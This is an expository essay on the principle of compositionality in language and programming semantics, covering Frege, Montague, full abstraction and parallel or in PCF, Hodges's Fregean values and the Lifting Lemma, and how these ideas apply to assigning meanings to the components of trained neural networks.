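# Compositionality as a principle for assigning meanings to parts of learned programs

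## What does the principle of compositionality say?

A language is compositional if the meaning of each complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how the parts fit together. Someone who knows what "brown" and "cow" mean, and how English puts adjectives in front of nouns, can work out "brown cow" without learning the phrase separately. The principle of compositionality is the claim that a given language, or every language, works this way. Logicians take the principle for granted, and computer scientists rely on it to give meanings to programs one fragment at a time. It has also shaped most formal work on the meaning of sentences since the 1970s. More recently, researchers who study trained neural networks have adopted compositionality as an aim. They want to say what each part of a network means and derive from that what the whole network does.

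The idea of compositionality is much older than the term. Pagin and Westerståhl report in *Compositionality* that the fourteenth-century logician John Buridan took the meaning of a complex expression to be the sum of the meanings of its non-logical terms. But "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" have the same parts and different meanings, so the arrangement of the parts must also matter. Many later writers credit the modern principle to Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, although historians disagree about whether he held it.

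### Parts, meanings and "determined"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, last revised November 2025) gives the standard wording of the principle: the meaning of a complex expression "is determined by its structure and the meanings of ...". To check this claim against a language, one must first settle what the constituents are, which kind of meaning is at issue, and what "determined" means.

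What counts as a part depends on the grammar. "Mary does not cry" may have two parts, "Mary" and "does not cry", or three, "Mary", "does not" and "cry". Janssen's *Compositionality* calls "part" a technical notion. For a natural language, linguists need evidence to choose between such divisions. In "the boy believed the book fell", "the book fell" is a part, and one sign is that a speaker can move it to the front: "the book fell, the boy believed". The same three words appear together in "the boy who put the note in the book fell", but there they are not a part, and a speaker could not move them. The parts are easier to identify in a programming language because its designers wrote the grammar down.

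Whether a language is compositional also depends on the kind of meaning assigned to its expressions. In Frege's logic, a sentence stands for a truth-value, true or false. If that truth-value is the sentence's meaning, then "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Cicero is identical to Cicero" have the same meaning, since both are true. But when "necessarily" is put in front of each, only the sentence about Cicero stays true, so truth-values are not compositional in a language that contains "necessarily". In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap addressed this problem with a richer kind of meaning, the intension. A sentence's intension is a function that gives its truth-value in every possible situation. Intensions are compositional in Carnap's language. There are thus many principles of compositionality, one for each notion of meaning, and a language can satisfy some of them and violate others.

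"Determined" has weaker and stronger readings. On the weakest, the meaning of the whole is a function of the structure and the part meanings, so the same inputs always give the same output. This allows even chaotic assignments of meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* imagines a language in which "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "Le chat aboie" that the cat dances, and "Le chat pue" that the skunk eats. A function from parts to wholes still exists, because no input receives two outputs. A stricter reading requires that someone who knows the parts and the structure could compute the meaning of the whole in a finite number of steps. The strictest requires the part meanings to be literal pieces of the whole meaning. The exact definitions below capture the weakest reading.

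### Two exact definitions

By one definition, a language is compositional if replacing parts of a meaningful expression with synonyms (expressions with the same meaning) never changes the meaning of the whole, as long as the result is also meaningful. For example, if "perspires" and "sweats" are synonyms in a compositional language, then "Sally perspires" and "Sally sweats" must also have the same meaning.

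The other definition goes back to the logician Richard Montague, who in 1970 treated both the expressions of a language and their meanings as algebras, sets with operations defined on them. Let F be a grammatical operation that builds one expression out of k smaller ones, e1 to ek, and let m be the function that assigns each expression its meaning. Then m is compositional if for every such F there is an operation G on meanings with

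m(F(e1, ..., ek)) = G(m(e1), ..., m(ek))

whenever the left-hand side exists. There are two routes from the small expressions to the final meaning. One can join the expressions and look up the meaning of the result, or look up the small meanings and combine those. The equation requires both routes to end in the same place, and mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism. Everything turns on what G receives as input, namely the meanings of the parts and nothing else about them: not their spelling, their length or the way someone built them.

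Arithmetic gives the plainest case. The University of Bristol's course notes *Denotational Semantics* define a small language of numerals and operation signs, in which a numeral means a number and each sign has an arithmetical operation as its G. The plus sign is a mark on the page and addition is something done to numbers, so it helps to keep expressions in quotation marks. For "4*5+2*3" the grammar puts the plus sign at the top, with "4*5" and "2*3" as its two immediate parts, and the calculation runs:

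m("4*5+2*3")
= m("4*5") + m("2*3")
= (m("4") × m("5")) + (m("2") × m("3"))
= (4 × 5) + (2 × 3)
= 20 + 6
= 26

The substitution test gives the same result. "4*5" and "20" are synonyms here, and replacing "4*5" with "20" in "4*5+2*3" gives "20+2*3", which still means 26. The test applies only to genuine parts. The string "5+2" also occurs in "4*5+2*3", and replacing it with its apparent synonym "7" gives "4*7*3", which means 84. This does not violate compositionality, because "5+2" is not a part of the expression.

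Pagin and Westerståhl show that the two definitions agree as long as every part of a meaningful expression is itself meaningful. If G exists, swapping synonyms leaves its inputs unchanged, so its output cannot change either. Conversely, if the substitution rule holds, we can construct G. To find its value for some meanings, we pick any expressions that have those meanings, join them with F, and take the meaning of the result. The rule guarantees that a different choice of expressions would give the same meaning. So we can check compositionality knowing only which expressions are synonymous, without a theory of what meanings are. *Compositionality in Context* (Baltag, van Benthem and Westerståhl, 2020) accordingly lets meanings be anything, from truth-values to sets of proofs or strategies in a game.

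The expression "x+1" has no fixed number as its meaning, because the value of x changes as the program runs. The Bristol notes, like Janssen, therefore take its meaning to be a function from states of the computer's memory to numbers. Given a state in which x holds 7, the function returns 8. "x+x" and "x*2" are then synonyms, since they return the same number in every state. Janssen also gives the example of an array, which is a numbered row of memory cells; "a[7]" refers to the contents of one of them. Some accounts of programming languages recognised only cells and their contents, which left the name "a" without a meaning of its own and complicated the rules for proving things about programs. The requirement that every part have a meaning led to a better account, in which "a" means a function from numbers to cells and the proof rules are simpler.

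### How much of the structure counts

In the equation above, G works only on the immediate parts. In "4*5+2*3", for example, the addition receives 20 as its left-hand input, with no record that it came from a multiplication. This is called local compositionality. Global compositionality is weaker because it lets the meaning of the whole depend on the entire structure, down to the smallest parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of "biblioklepts", a rare synonym of "book thieves". Local compositionality requires "biblioklepts steal" and "book thieves steal" to mean the same thing, while global compositionality allows their meanings to differ, because "book thieves" has an internal structure that the single word lacks.

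Locality is a strong restriction. Nefdt and Potts (2024) give an example in *Compositionality*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. If "the kitten ate the treat" and "the treat was eaten by the kitten" have the same meaning, no rule that combines this meaning with anything further can depend on which noun was the subject. But this restriction is also most of what makes compositionality useful. Pagin and Westerståhl point out that if only global compositionality held, the effect of a complicated construction would not follow from the effects of the simpler ones inside it, and speakers would have to learn infinitely many constructions one at a time.

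Compositionality does not imply that a complex meaning is built out of the meanings of its parts, as a wall is built out of bricks. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls that further claim the building principle. The expression "4*5+2*3" means 26, but the number 26 does not contain a 4 or a 5, and nobody could recover the expression from it, since "13*2" also means 26. Frege seems to have wanted the stronger claim, at least for thoughts, because he wrote that the structure of a sentence serves as an image of the structure of the thought. Baltag and colleagues reject even the milder assumption that compositional meanings grow more complex as expressions do. In the algebra of sets, for example, a long formula and a single letter both denote a set, and the formula's set need not be more complicated.

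### Frege's context principle

In 1884 Frege wrote that one should never ask what a word means in isolation, but only in the context of a sentence. People do learn many words this way. A child may learn "four" from sentences such as "Jupiter has four moons" without ever hearing the word defined. But Frege's rule looks like the opposite of compositionality, because if words get their meanings from sentences, it is unclear how sentences can get theirs from words.

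Janssen concludes that they cannot, and that Frege rejected compositionality when he wrote those lines. The rule does exclude compositionality if it is read as a ban on meanings for single words, but most of the recent literature reads the rule differently. The principle of compositionality in its usual form is about what fixes what, and fixing can run both ways, as the length of a square's side fixes its area and the area fixes the length. As the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, the principle makes no claim about which meanings come first or explain the others.

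Suppose, for example, that a student knows the numerals but has never seen the sign "*", and a teacher gives the value of every expression that contains it, such as 20 for "4*5" and 6 for "2*3". The student can work out from these wholes that the sign stands for multiplication, as the context principle describes. The values of the wholes then follow from the parts by the homomorphism equation, as compositionality requires. The student needs many wholes, however. The value of "2*2" alone leaves open whether the sign stands for multiplication, addition or raising to a power, since all three give 4. A version of the context principle on which any single sentence fixes the meanings of all its words is therefore far too strong, but a version that appeals to all the sentences containing a word is consistent with compositionality. In *Semantic Compositionality*, Pelletier finds the two principles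 to be more or less the same once the meaning of a term is taken to be its contribution to everything that contains it.

### Productivity and systematicity

The most common argument that natural languages are compositional starts from productivity, the ability of speakers to understand sentences they have never encountered. Few people have heard the sentence "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television", but every competent speaker of English understands it. They know the words and the grammar. If these fix the meaning of the sentence, then speakers already know enough to understand it, and compositionality explains how they can understand new sentences.

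A related argument starts from systematicity, the fact that people who understand certain sentences also understand related ones. Someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" will also understand "the dog is awake" and "the cat is asleep". Compositionality predicts this, since the new sentences use the same parts and rules. But the pattern is less regular than these examples suggest. It is not obvious that everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch", and a person can know what a natural disaster and a wine selection are without knowing what natural selection is.

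Both are inferences to the best explanation, so they are only as good as the competition is poor, and there is a serious competitor. What speakers need is some procedure for computing the meanings of new sentences, and a procedure can be perfectly computable without being compositional. In Pagin and Westerståhl's formulation, the operation that computes the meaning of the whole may take the part expressions themselves as inputs, alongside their meanings. Imagine a language in which "+" means ordinary addition, except that the result goes up by one whenever a multiplication sign stands on the left. In this language "20+6" means 26 and "4*5+6" means 27, although "20" and "4*5" both mean 20. Substitution of synonyms fails, and so does compositionality. Yet a pupil could learn the rule in a minute and apply it to new expressions for ever. (One could repair matters by letting the meaning of "4*5"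 record that it is a product, a kind of repair so widely available that some have doubted whether the bare principle excludes anything.)

Pagin and Westerståhl conclude that nearly all the familiar arguments for compositionality support only computability. Their best candidate for closing the gap is economy, since a listener who works compositionally may need fewer steps to reach an interpretation, but they present this as a suggestion that needs further work. Defenders can also cite the principle's success as a working hypothesis, since linguists have repeatedly found compositional analyses for constructions that at first seemed to resist them. Neither argument rules out exceptions, and idioms such as "kick the bucket" are the usual candidates.

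### Language models and programs nobody wrote

The 2025 version of the Stanford article adds a challenge from large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). These models handle new sentences and recombine old ones fluently. If they do so without anything like an internal grammar or a compositional assignment of meanings, then productivity and systematicity do not require compositionality, and the two classic arguments for it are much weaker.

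The conclusion depends mostly on the "if", and the Stanford article leaves open whether that condition holds. Nefdt and Potts lean the other way. They write that large models seem, at least in some cases, to arrive at partial compositional analyses merely from training on text, and that this may be why they cope with new expressions. Their article also distinguishes claims that people in the debate often conflate. A system has outcome compositionality if its inputs and outputs look compositional from outside, which a large enough stock of memorised phrases could achieve. It has process compositionality only if it carries out steps that correspond to the compositional analysis. Fluent text is evidence of outcome compositionality, but finding out about the process requires examining the system's internals. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) similarly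 criticises an existing review of neural networks, whose central question was whether they replicate the "behavioral signatures of compositionality".

The inside of a neural network is mostly numbers. The weights are numbers that training gradually adjusts until the outputs are good, and they usually stay fixed after that. The activations are the numbers that the network computes from a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next. A neuron is a small unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total, which gives one activation. Networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones. Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token of the text. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from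 it and adds the result back in, and the model derives its prediction from the final version. An attention head is a unit inside a layer that carries information from one token to another. For each token, it computes how much to draw on each available token, usually the token itself and those before it, and adds a vector mixed in those proportions to the residual stream.

A network of this kind is a learned program, because training produced its computation and no person wrote it. For written programs, Janssen notes that proving anything about a program, such as that it will eventually stop, requires a formal account of what its expressions mean. If that account is compositional, an engineer can divide the problem, check each piece separately, and replace a slow piece with a faster one that has the same meaning, without rereading the rest. People who study networks hope that assigning meanings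 to the parts will likewise let them predict what a model will do on untried inputs, trace a mistake to the component responsible, and change that component knowing what else will change.

An ordinary program has a grammar, named variables and functions written for a purpose, all of which help a reader assign meanings to its parts. A trained network consists of an architecture and a very large file of weights. Its designers can say how the layers connect, but not whether a neuron, an attention head or a pattern spread across thousands of neurons should count as a part, or what kind of meaning such a part could have. They can, however, run the whole program on any input they like and observe the output.

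## How can the behaviour of a whole program fix the meanings of its parts?

Computer scientists can say what a written program means either by running it and recording the result or by translating it, phrase by phrase, into mathematics. Running gives results only for complete programs, while translation gives every fragment a meaning. Since the 1970s, researchers have worked out when the two methods agree, and so how far the behaviour of whole programs determines the meanings of their parts.

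### Commands as functions

The phrase-by-phrase translation is denotational semantics, which Christopher Strachey and Dana Scott developed around 1970. Each phrase denotes a mathematical object, and these denotations combine as the homomorphism equation requires. While "x+1" denotes a function from memory states to numbers, a command changes the memory, so it denotes a function from states to states. Take a program of two lines, in which ":=" stores the value on the right in the variable on the left:

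x := x+1;
x := x*2

The first command denotes the function that takes any state in which x holds n to the same state with n+1 in x. The second denotes the function that replaces n with 2n. The semicolon needs a meaning too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Games, Full Abstraction and Full Completeness* (2017), it stands for the composition of functions:

M(c1; c2)(s) = M(c2)(M(c1)(s))

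Here c1 and c2 are commands, s is a state, and M(c) is the function that c denotes. If x starts at 3, the first function gives 4, and the second turns that 4 into 8. The whole program denotes the function that replaces n with 2(n+1). The program "x := x*2; x := x+2" denotes the same function, so the two programs are synonyms, although they do different arithmetic. Swapping the two lines of the original program changes its meaning to the function that replaces n with 2n+1.

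### Testing a fragment in every context

Someone had to choose these functions, and an engineer might prefer to rely on behaviour alone. But a fragment such as "x+1" does not run by itself, so the engineer must first put it in a complete program. A context C is a program with a gap in it, and C[e] is the result of putting the phrase e into the gap. Two phrases e and f are contextually equivalent if, for every context C that turns them into complete programs and every value v, C[e] produces v exactly when C[f] does. Plotkin (1977), in *LCF Considered as a Programming Language*, justifies this definition by observing that phrases interest us only as parts of programs. Robin Milner similarly held that two computing systems are indistinguishable if "we cannot tell them apart without pulling them apart".

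The definition has to cover every context, because a fragment can have effects that only some contexts reveal. Suppose all variables start at 0 and we can observe only the final value of x. Then "x := 0" and "x := 0; y := 1" both produce 0. But if we add "x := y" to the end of each, the first produces 0 and the second produces 1. If we compared the fragments only by running them alone, we would treat two different commands as the same.

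A denotational semantics should at least be adequate, meaning that a complete program has the same denotation as a value v exactly when running the program produces v. In the University of Cambridge lecture slides *Denotational Semantics for PCF*, soundness means that a program that produces v has the same denotation as v, and adequacy means only the converse. Together with compositionality, these two conditions imply that phrases with the same denotation are contextually equivalent. Suppose e and f have the same denotation and, for some context C, the program C[e] produces v. By soundness, C[e] has the same denotation as v. By compositionality, C[f] has the same denotation as C[e]. By adequacy, C[f] produces v. The same argument works with e and f swapped. Comparing two denotations therefore covers infinitely many contexts, which nobody could test one by one.

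The converse, that contextually equivalent phrases have the same denotation, is harder to establish. A semantics is fully abstract if both directions hold. If the converse fails, the semantics gives different denotations to some phrases that could replace each other in any program without changing its observable behaviour.

### Parallel or

Plotkin found such a failure in PCF, a small language for computing with numbers and truth-values. PCF has conditionals ("if ... then ... else"), recursion, and functions that take other functions as inputs. Because recursion allows some programs to run forever, the standard model, based on Scott's mathematics, includes an extra value, "undefined", for computations that never give an answer. The model includes every function for which more information about the input can add to the output but never change what was already given, and each finite piece of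 output depends on only a finite piece of input.

An ordinary PCF program for "or" examines its first input, returns true if that input is true, and otherwise returns the second input. If the first input runs for ever, so does the program, even when the second input is true. A mirror-image program examines the second input first. A third function, parallel or, returns true if either input is true, even if the other runs for ever.

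| First input, second input | "Or", first input first | "Or", second input first | Parallel or |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, undefined | true | undefined | true |
| undefined, true | undefined | true | true |
| false, false | false | false | false |

*Intensionality, Definability and Computation* (Abramsky, 2014) explains that a machine can compute parallel or by running the two inputs alternately, one step at a time, and stopping as soon as either gives true. The standard model contains parallel or because the function meets both of the model's conditions. But a PCF program can't compute it, because the program has to examine its inputs in some definite order and waits forever if the first one never finishes.

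Plotkin used this gap to construct two programs, T0 and T1. Each takes a function f of two truth-values and checks that f(true, undefined) is true, that f(undefined, true) is true, and that f(false, false) is false. If f passes all three checks, T0 returns 0 and T1 returns 1. Otherwise both run forever. In the standard model T0 and T1 have different denotations, because parallel or passes the checks. But no function that PCF can express passes them. Such a function would have to return true for some inputs and false for others, so it would have to examine at least one input. Whichever it examined first, one of the first two checks would supply a never-ending computation there, and the function would never return. Plotkin turned this reasoning into a proof that no context separates T0 from T1. They are therefore contextually equivalent but have different denotations, so the standard model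 is not fully abstract.

Plotkin points out that if a system for proving facts about programs relies on the standard model, it may be unable to prove that T0 and T1 are interchangeable, even though they are.

One remedy is to enlarge the language. Plotkin proved that the standard model becomes fully abstract once PCF includes parallel or. T0 and T1 keep the same texts and denotations, but they are no longer synonyms. A context in the larger language can supply them with parallel or, and then one returns 0 and the other returns 1.

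The other remedy is to shrink the model. Milner showed in 1977 that PCF has essentially only one fully abstract model, but he built it from PCF's own terms by merging those that are contextually equivalent. *Game Semantics* (Curien, 2022) remarks that this merging makes the model less appealing. Gérard Berry tried to describe a model directly, excluding parallel-or by requiring each piece of output to have a single smallest piece of input responsible for it. His model still admits another function that no PCF program can compute, which takes three inputs and returns true on (true, false, undefined), (false, undefined, true) and (undefined, true, false).

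In the 1990s two groups of researchers found a better description in game semantics, which treats a program as a strategy in a two-player game against its context. For example, a program might take a function f and a number x and return f(x)+2. The context starts by requesting an output. The program then requests the output of f, and the context, which supplies f, requests an input for it. The program requests x and passes the reply, say 5, to f. If f returns 25, the program returns 27. Parallel or has no such strategy, because a player makes one request at a time and must wait for the reply. The two groups also restricted what information from earlier moves a strategy may use, and required the most recent open request to be answered first. They proved that every finite strategy that obeys these rules is the strategy of some PCF program. However, strategies are more detailed than functions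 because they record the order of evaluation. Abramsky notes that a fully abstract model still requires merging the strategies that no context can tell apart.

No algorithm can always determine whether two program fragments behave the same in every context, even though there is a mathematical fact about whether they do. Ralph Loader proved in 2001 that this relation, called contextual equivalence, is undecidable even for a version of PCF whose only data are truth-values.

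### Known wholes and unknown parts

The logician Wilfrid Hodges posed the problem for languages in general. Suppose that we know the meanings of certain expressions, the wholes, and want meanings for everything else. For Frege the wholes were sentences, and for a computer scientist they are complete programs, whose meanings are their results. Hodges (2005), in *The interplay of fact and theory in separating syntax from meaning*, says that two parts e and f have the same Fregean value if, for every context C:

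1. C[e] is one of the wholes exactly when C[f] is, and
2. if they are wholes, they have the same meaning.

The Fregean value of a part is thus its contribution to the meanings of all the wholes that contain it. This definition makes one reading of Frege's context principle precise. Formally, the value is the class of all parts that make the same contribution. Without the first clause, two parts that never fit into the same context would count as synonyms by default. Contextual equivalence in a programming language is the special case in which the wholes are complete programs.

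Hodges's Lifting Lemma shows that the Fregean value of a phrase within a larger whole depends on the Fregean values of the phrases inside it, provided that every expression occurs inside at least one whole with a known meaning. If we replace the parts of an expression with others that have the same Fregean values, the result is also an expression, with the same Fregean value. This is not obvious from the definition, which mentions only the wholes.

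The proof relies on nesting contexts. Let e and f have the same Fregean value, which means they behave alike in every context, and let F be an operation that builds a larger phrase from either of them. For any context H, H(F(_)) is also a context, with a gap that e or f can fill. Since e and f behave alike in it, F(e) and F(f) behave alike in H. This holds for every H, so F(e) and F(f) have the same Fregean value. If F has several parts, we replace them one at a time.

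Fregean values therefore satisfy the homomorphism equation whatever the original meanings were. Hodges writes that their compositionality is "a theorem, not an assumption". He calls the operation that combines the values a Hayyan function, after Abu Hayyan, a linguist in fourteenth-century Egypt who argued that the constructions of a language rest on convention just as its words do. The condition on wholes matters because a phrase that occurs in none of them makes no observable contribution. All such phrases receive the same empty value.

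Westerståhl shows in *On the Compositional Extension Problem* that Fregean values are also the only ones that meet two requirements. Two parts must have different meanings if some context separates them, and the same meaning if none does. Any two semantics that meet these requirements therefore agree on which parts are synonyms. Behaviour thus fixes the synonyms, though we may label each class of synonyms as we like.

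### When the known meanings do not extend

The wholes can also occur inside larger wholes, so they receive Fregean values of their own, which may be finer than the meanings we started from. For example, if the contexts include "necessarily", two sentences with the same truth-value can have different Fregean values. Hodges proved that the original meanings stay the same exactly when they are already compositional and have the Husserl property, which requires synonymous expressions to fit into the same contexts.

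English may lack the Husserl property. Werning, in *Compositionality, Context, Categories and the Indeterminacy of Translation*, discusses "likely" and "probable", which many people would call synonyms, even though "Alex is likely to leave" is grammatical and "Alex is probable to leave" is not. A defender of the property can deny that the words are synonyms, or argue that the second sentence is meaningful despite being ungrammatical. Whether two words violate the property can also depend on how the linguist writes the grammar. Westerståhl points out that "run" and "runs" violate it if a rule takes either form as its input, but not if the rule takes only "run" and adds the "s" where the subject requires it.

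The extension problem is to give every expression a meaning while keeping the known meanings and compositionality. If the known meanings are compositional and have the Husserl property, and every expression occurs in some whole, the Fregean values solve it. Westerståhl shows that compositionality of the known meanings alone does not guarantee a solution. His example is schematic, but it can be illustrated with names. Suppose that "Cicero" and "Tully" are synonyms, and that "Tully's father" and "Marcus" are synonyms, but that "Cicero's father slept" and "Marcus slept" differ in meaning. "Cicero's father" and "Tully's father slept" have no meanings yet. The known meanings are compositional, because the chain of substitutions connecting the two meaningful sentences passes through expressions without meanings. But any compositional extension would have to give "Cicero's father" the same meaning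 as "Tully's father", and therefore the same meaning as "Marcus". "Cicero's father slept" and "Marcus slept" would then have to mean the same, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

If the known meanings are compositional and have the Husserl property, a compositional extension exists even when some expressions occur in no whole, although the extension may lack the Husserl property. Westerståhl's main theorem drops that property and requires only that the known meanings be compositional and that every part of a meaningful expression already have a meaning. This suits a linguist who understands a fragment of a language and wants to continue to the rest, though there will usually be many possible extensions. Westerståhl left open the case where every expression occurs in some whole but the Husserl property fails.

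Werning applies Hodges's theorem to an argument by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine held that even if a translator correctly matches whole sentences about observable scenes, many incompatible translations of their words will fit everything that speakers do. Werning replies that if those sentences have definite meanings and the language satisfies the theorem's conditions, then their words also have definite meanings, apart from the choice of labels. Hodges agrees that Fregean values are definite within one language, but says the difficulty lies in comparing two languages. The words of one language do not generally fit into the sentences of the other, so the substitution test cannot be applied.

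### The parity example

Arithmetic shows how strongly Fregean values depend on the stock of contexts. Suppose the expressions are numerals and everything we can build from them by adding and multiplying, and an observer learns only whether each result is odd or even. Then 3 and 5 have the same Fregean value, because if we add the same number to both, or multiply both by the same number, the results are either both odd or both even, and further steps of this kind never change that. For example, "3*7+2" gives 23 and "5*7+2" gives 37, both odd. All odd numbers share one Fregean value and all even numbers share another. The values combine by simple rules, such as that odd plus odd is even.

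If we add an operation, half, that divides a number by two and rounds down, then 3 and 5 no longer have the same Fregean value, even though the observer still learns only parity. Half of 3 is 1, which is odd, and half of 5 is 2, which is even. Some pairs need more than one halving. Halving 3 and 7 once gives 1 and 3, both odd, but halving them again gives 0 and 1. Repeated halving reveals a number's binary digits, and any two different numbers differ in at least one digit, so enough halvings will separate them. Each number therefore has its own Fregean value, and there are now infinitely many values instead of two.

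Trying only some of the contexts can easily mislead. The numbers 3 and 1,027 differ by 1,024, or 2 to the tenth power, and they agree in every context that halves at most nine times. The tenth halving turns them into 0 and 1. Limiting the tests can also destroy compositionality. If each test may halve only once, 3 and 7 count as synonyms, but their halves do not, because halving 1 and 3 gives 0 and 1. The proof of the Lifting Lemma avoids this problem by counting every nesting of contexts as a context.

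Hodges lists four choices that affect Fregean values: how to divide expressions into parts, which parts to treat as the smallest, which fragment of the language to study, and what to record about the wholes. Adding an operation enlarges the fragment. Recording the number itself instead of its parity changes the last choice, and immediately separates 3 from 5. The choice of fragment matters in English too. "He was very angry" is normal and "he was very furious" is odd, so "angry" and "furious" differ in a fragment that contains "very" but might not differ in one without it. But once someone has made all four choices, the Fregean values are a matter of fact.

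### Knowing that two meanings are the same

Even then, the theory does not specify what the values are. In the earlier *Compositionality is not the problem* (1998), Hodges warns that the principle of compositionality concerns only when two expressions have the same meaning, not what that meaning is. He calls the second question the representation problem. In the arithmetic without halving, the theory gives us two classes of numerals and a table for combining them. We call the classes "odd" and "even" because we already know arithmetic, but someone who did not could call them "black" and "white" and predict every observation equally well.

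Finding a good description of Fregean values can be a substantial achievement, as Baltag and colleagues illustrate with examples from logic. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", a complete sentence is true or false in a given situation, but a formula such as "x is taller than y" has no truth value until x and y stand for something. The Lifting Lemma guarantees that such formulas have Fregean values, but it does not supply Alfred Tarski's 1933 description, in which the formula's meaning is essentially the set of assignments of objects to x and y that make it true. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka claimed that a later system, independence-friendly logic, could have no compositional semantics. The Lemma implies that it has one, but finding usable values took separate work by Hodges, who used sets of sets of assignments. Milner's model of PCF still lacks such a description,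 since it defines a term's meaning only as the class of terms equivalent to it.

### A component with one context

Plotkin, Hodges and Westerståhl wrote about languages, so applying their results to trained networks is an inference. Trained networks meet the requirement that every part occur in some meaningful whole, since each component belongs to a network that produces outputs. The difficulty is that the components lack varied contexts. A phrase of PCF can occur in infinitely many programs, whereas an attention head in the fifth layer of a language model occurs in one place, with the same components before and after it. New inputs change the numbers that reach the head but not the surrounding weights.

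With a single context, Fregean values still exist, but they are not very informative. A component has the same value as every replacement that would leave the network's outputs unchanged on all inputs. For example, a component might count the opening brackets in a text, in a network whose later layers use only the parity of the count. A replacement that computed only the parity would have the same Fregean value. This value alone therefore cannot distinguish "it counts brackets" from "it tracks whether the number of brackets is odd". A context that halved the component's output would distinguish them, but this network has no such context.

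Researchers therefore have to supply further contexts themselves. They can intervene on the rest of the network, for instance by copying an internal state from one run into another, so that the component's output is used under conditions that do not occur in ordinary runs. They can also transplant the component to another position or network. Transplants raise the difficulty that Hodges saw in comparing two languages. Two networks may encode the same information differently, so a transplanted component may fail only because nothing translates between the encodings.

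The grammar of PCF determines which contexts are legitimate, but for a network, researchers have to choose them. If they choose too few, they may treat two components as the same even though the components would behave differently in a case that matters. If they allow any intervention, they may separate components that differ only on activations that no real input produces, much as parallel or separates T0 from T1. A claim about a component's meaning is therefore incomplete until it specifies the contexts in which it should hold. Those contexts also have to nest. If researchers test a neuron in one set of contexts and the layer around it in an unrelated set, the Lifting Lemma does not guarantee that the layer's meaning will follow from the meanings of its neurons.

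## Does the principle rule anything out?

Fregean values combine compositionally no matter what meanings were first assigned to the wholes. This is convenient, but if a compositional semantics is nearly always available, we may learn nothing about a language by calling it compositional. Several mathematical results seem to support that conclusion. Each changes the grammar or the meanings, so it helps to start with a case where both stay fixed.

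In *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), Zadrozny compares two grammars for numerals. One adds each new digit at the right-hand end, so "27" comes from "2" by adding "7". If the old numeral means n and the new digit means d, the result means 10n + d, and the grammar is compositional. The other grammar adds each new digit at the left-hand end. "7" and "007" both mean seven, but putting "2" in front of them gives "27" and "2007". If meanings are ordinary numbers, this grammar is not compositional, because the combining function would have to return two different numbers for the same inputs, two and seven.

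### Ways to make the failure disappear

In 1983 Theo Janssen proved that we can make a semantics compositional by changing the grammar while keeping the meanings. Westerståhl (1998) states the theorem in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*. For any set of expressions that a computer program could list, with any meanings, some grammar produces those expressions and some compositional semantics gives each its assigned meaning. For the numerals, a harmless change is enough, since we can add digits on the right. In general, though, the new grammar need not resemble the old one. Its rules imitate the steps of a machine that writes out the expressions. Every string stands for itself until the last step, when the semantic rule looks up the meaning of the finished string.

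Zadrozny keeps the grammar and replaces the meanings. Let m(s) be the old meaning of an expression s, and let s.t be the expression formed by writing s in front of t. Zadrozny proves that there is always a new assignment of meanings, μ, with

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t))

μ(s)(s) = m(s)

μ assigns each expression a function as its new meaning. The first equation makes μ compositional, because the new meaning of a combination of s and t is the new meaning of s applied to the new meaning of t. The second equation lets us recover the old meaning of s by applying its new meaning to the expression s itself.

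These functions are large tables. The table for "2" has one entry for "7", which leads to 27, and another for "007", which leads to 2007. The entries do not clash, because "7" and "007" now have different tables as their meanings. The method also handles idioms. Zadrozny gives "high" an entry for "wall" that yields a high wall and an entry for "seas" that yields an open sea. Requiring the new meanings to be computable excludes nothing either, because a program that can compute the old meanings can also fill in the tables. Zadrozny points out in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* that one can even give each letter of the alphabet a meaning from which the ordinary meaning of every sentence follows.

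Paul Horwich's 1997 argument leaves the grammar and the meanings of words unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horwich considers the view that the meaning of a complex expression is its grammatical tree, with the meanings of the words attached at the tips. Combining two meanings then only requires joining two trees, which works whatever the words mean. But on this view, few expressions are synonyms. For example, "book thief" has a branching tree and "biblioklept" does not, so the two could never mean the same thing.

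The crudest way to satisfy the principle, without any theorem, is to declare that every whole is a single part with no internal structure. The principle applies only to complex expressions, so if there are none, it cannot fail. Some defenders of compositionality do this on a small scale when they treat "kick the bucket" as a single dictionary entry meaning "die". The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this begs the question unless there is a reason other than meaning to treat idioms as unstructured.

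### What has to stay fixed

Westerståhl accepts the theorems and denies that they show the principle to be empty. If arbitrary changes are allowed, a much shorter proof will do. Let the new meaning of each expression a be the pair consisting of a and its old meaning:

m′(a) = (a, m(a))

Under m′, no two expressions have the same meaning, so the substitution test has no synonyms to work on and m′ is automatically compositional. The old meaning remains as the second member of the pair. We clearly learn nothing about language from this trick, and Westerståhl thinks we learn no more from the longer proofs. Werning (2005), in *Right and Wrong Reasons for Compositionality*, mentions an even simpler trick, in which every expression means itself. Werning suggests excluding such cases by requiring a language to have at least two different expressions with the same meaning.

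Ali Kazmi and Francis Jeffry Pelletier also replied to Zadrozny in 1998. According to Lappin and Zadrozny's *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, Kazmi and Pelletier objected that μ is not a semantics for the original language, because it assigns functions where m assigned meanings. They added that if recovering the old meanings is all that matters, each expression might as well mean itself. Lappin and Zadrozny answer that semanticists have replaced simple meanings with functions since Montague, who did so even for proper names. They also point out that we can recover the old meaning from μ(s) alone, but need m to recover it from the expression itself.

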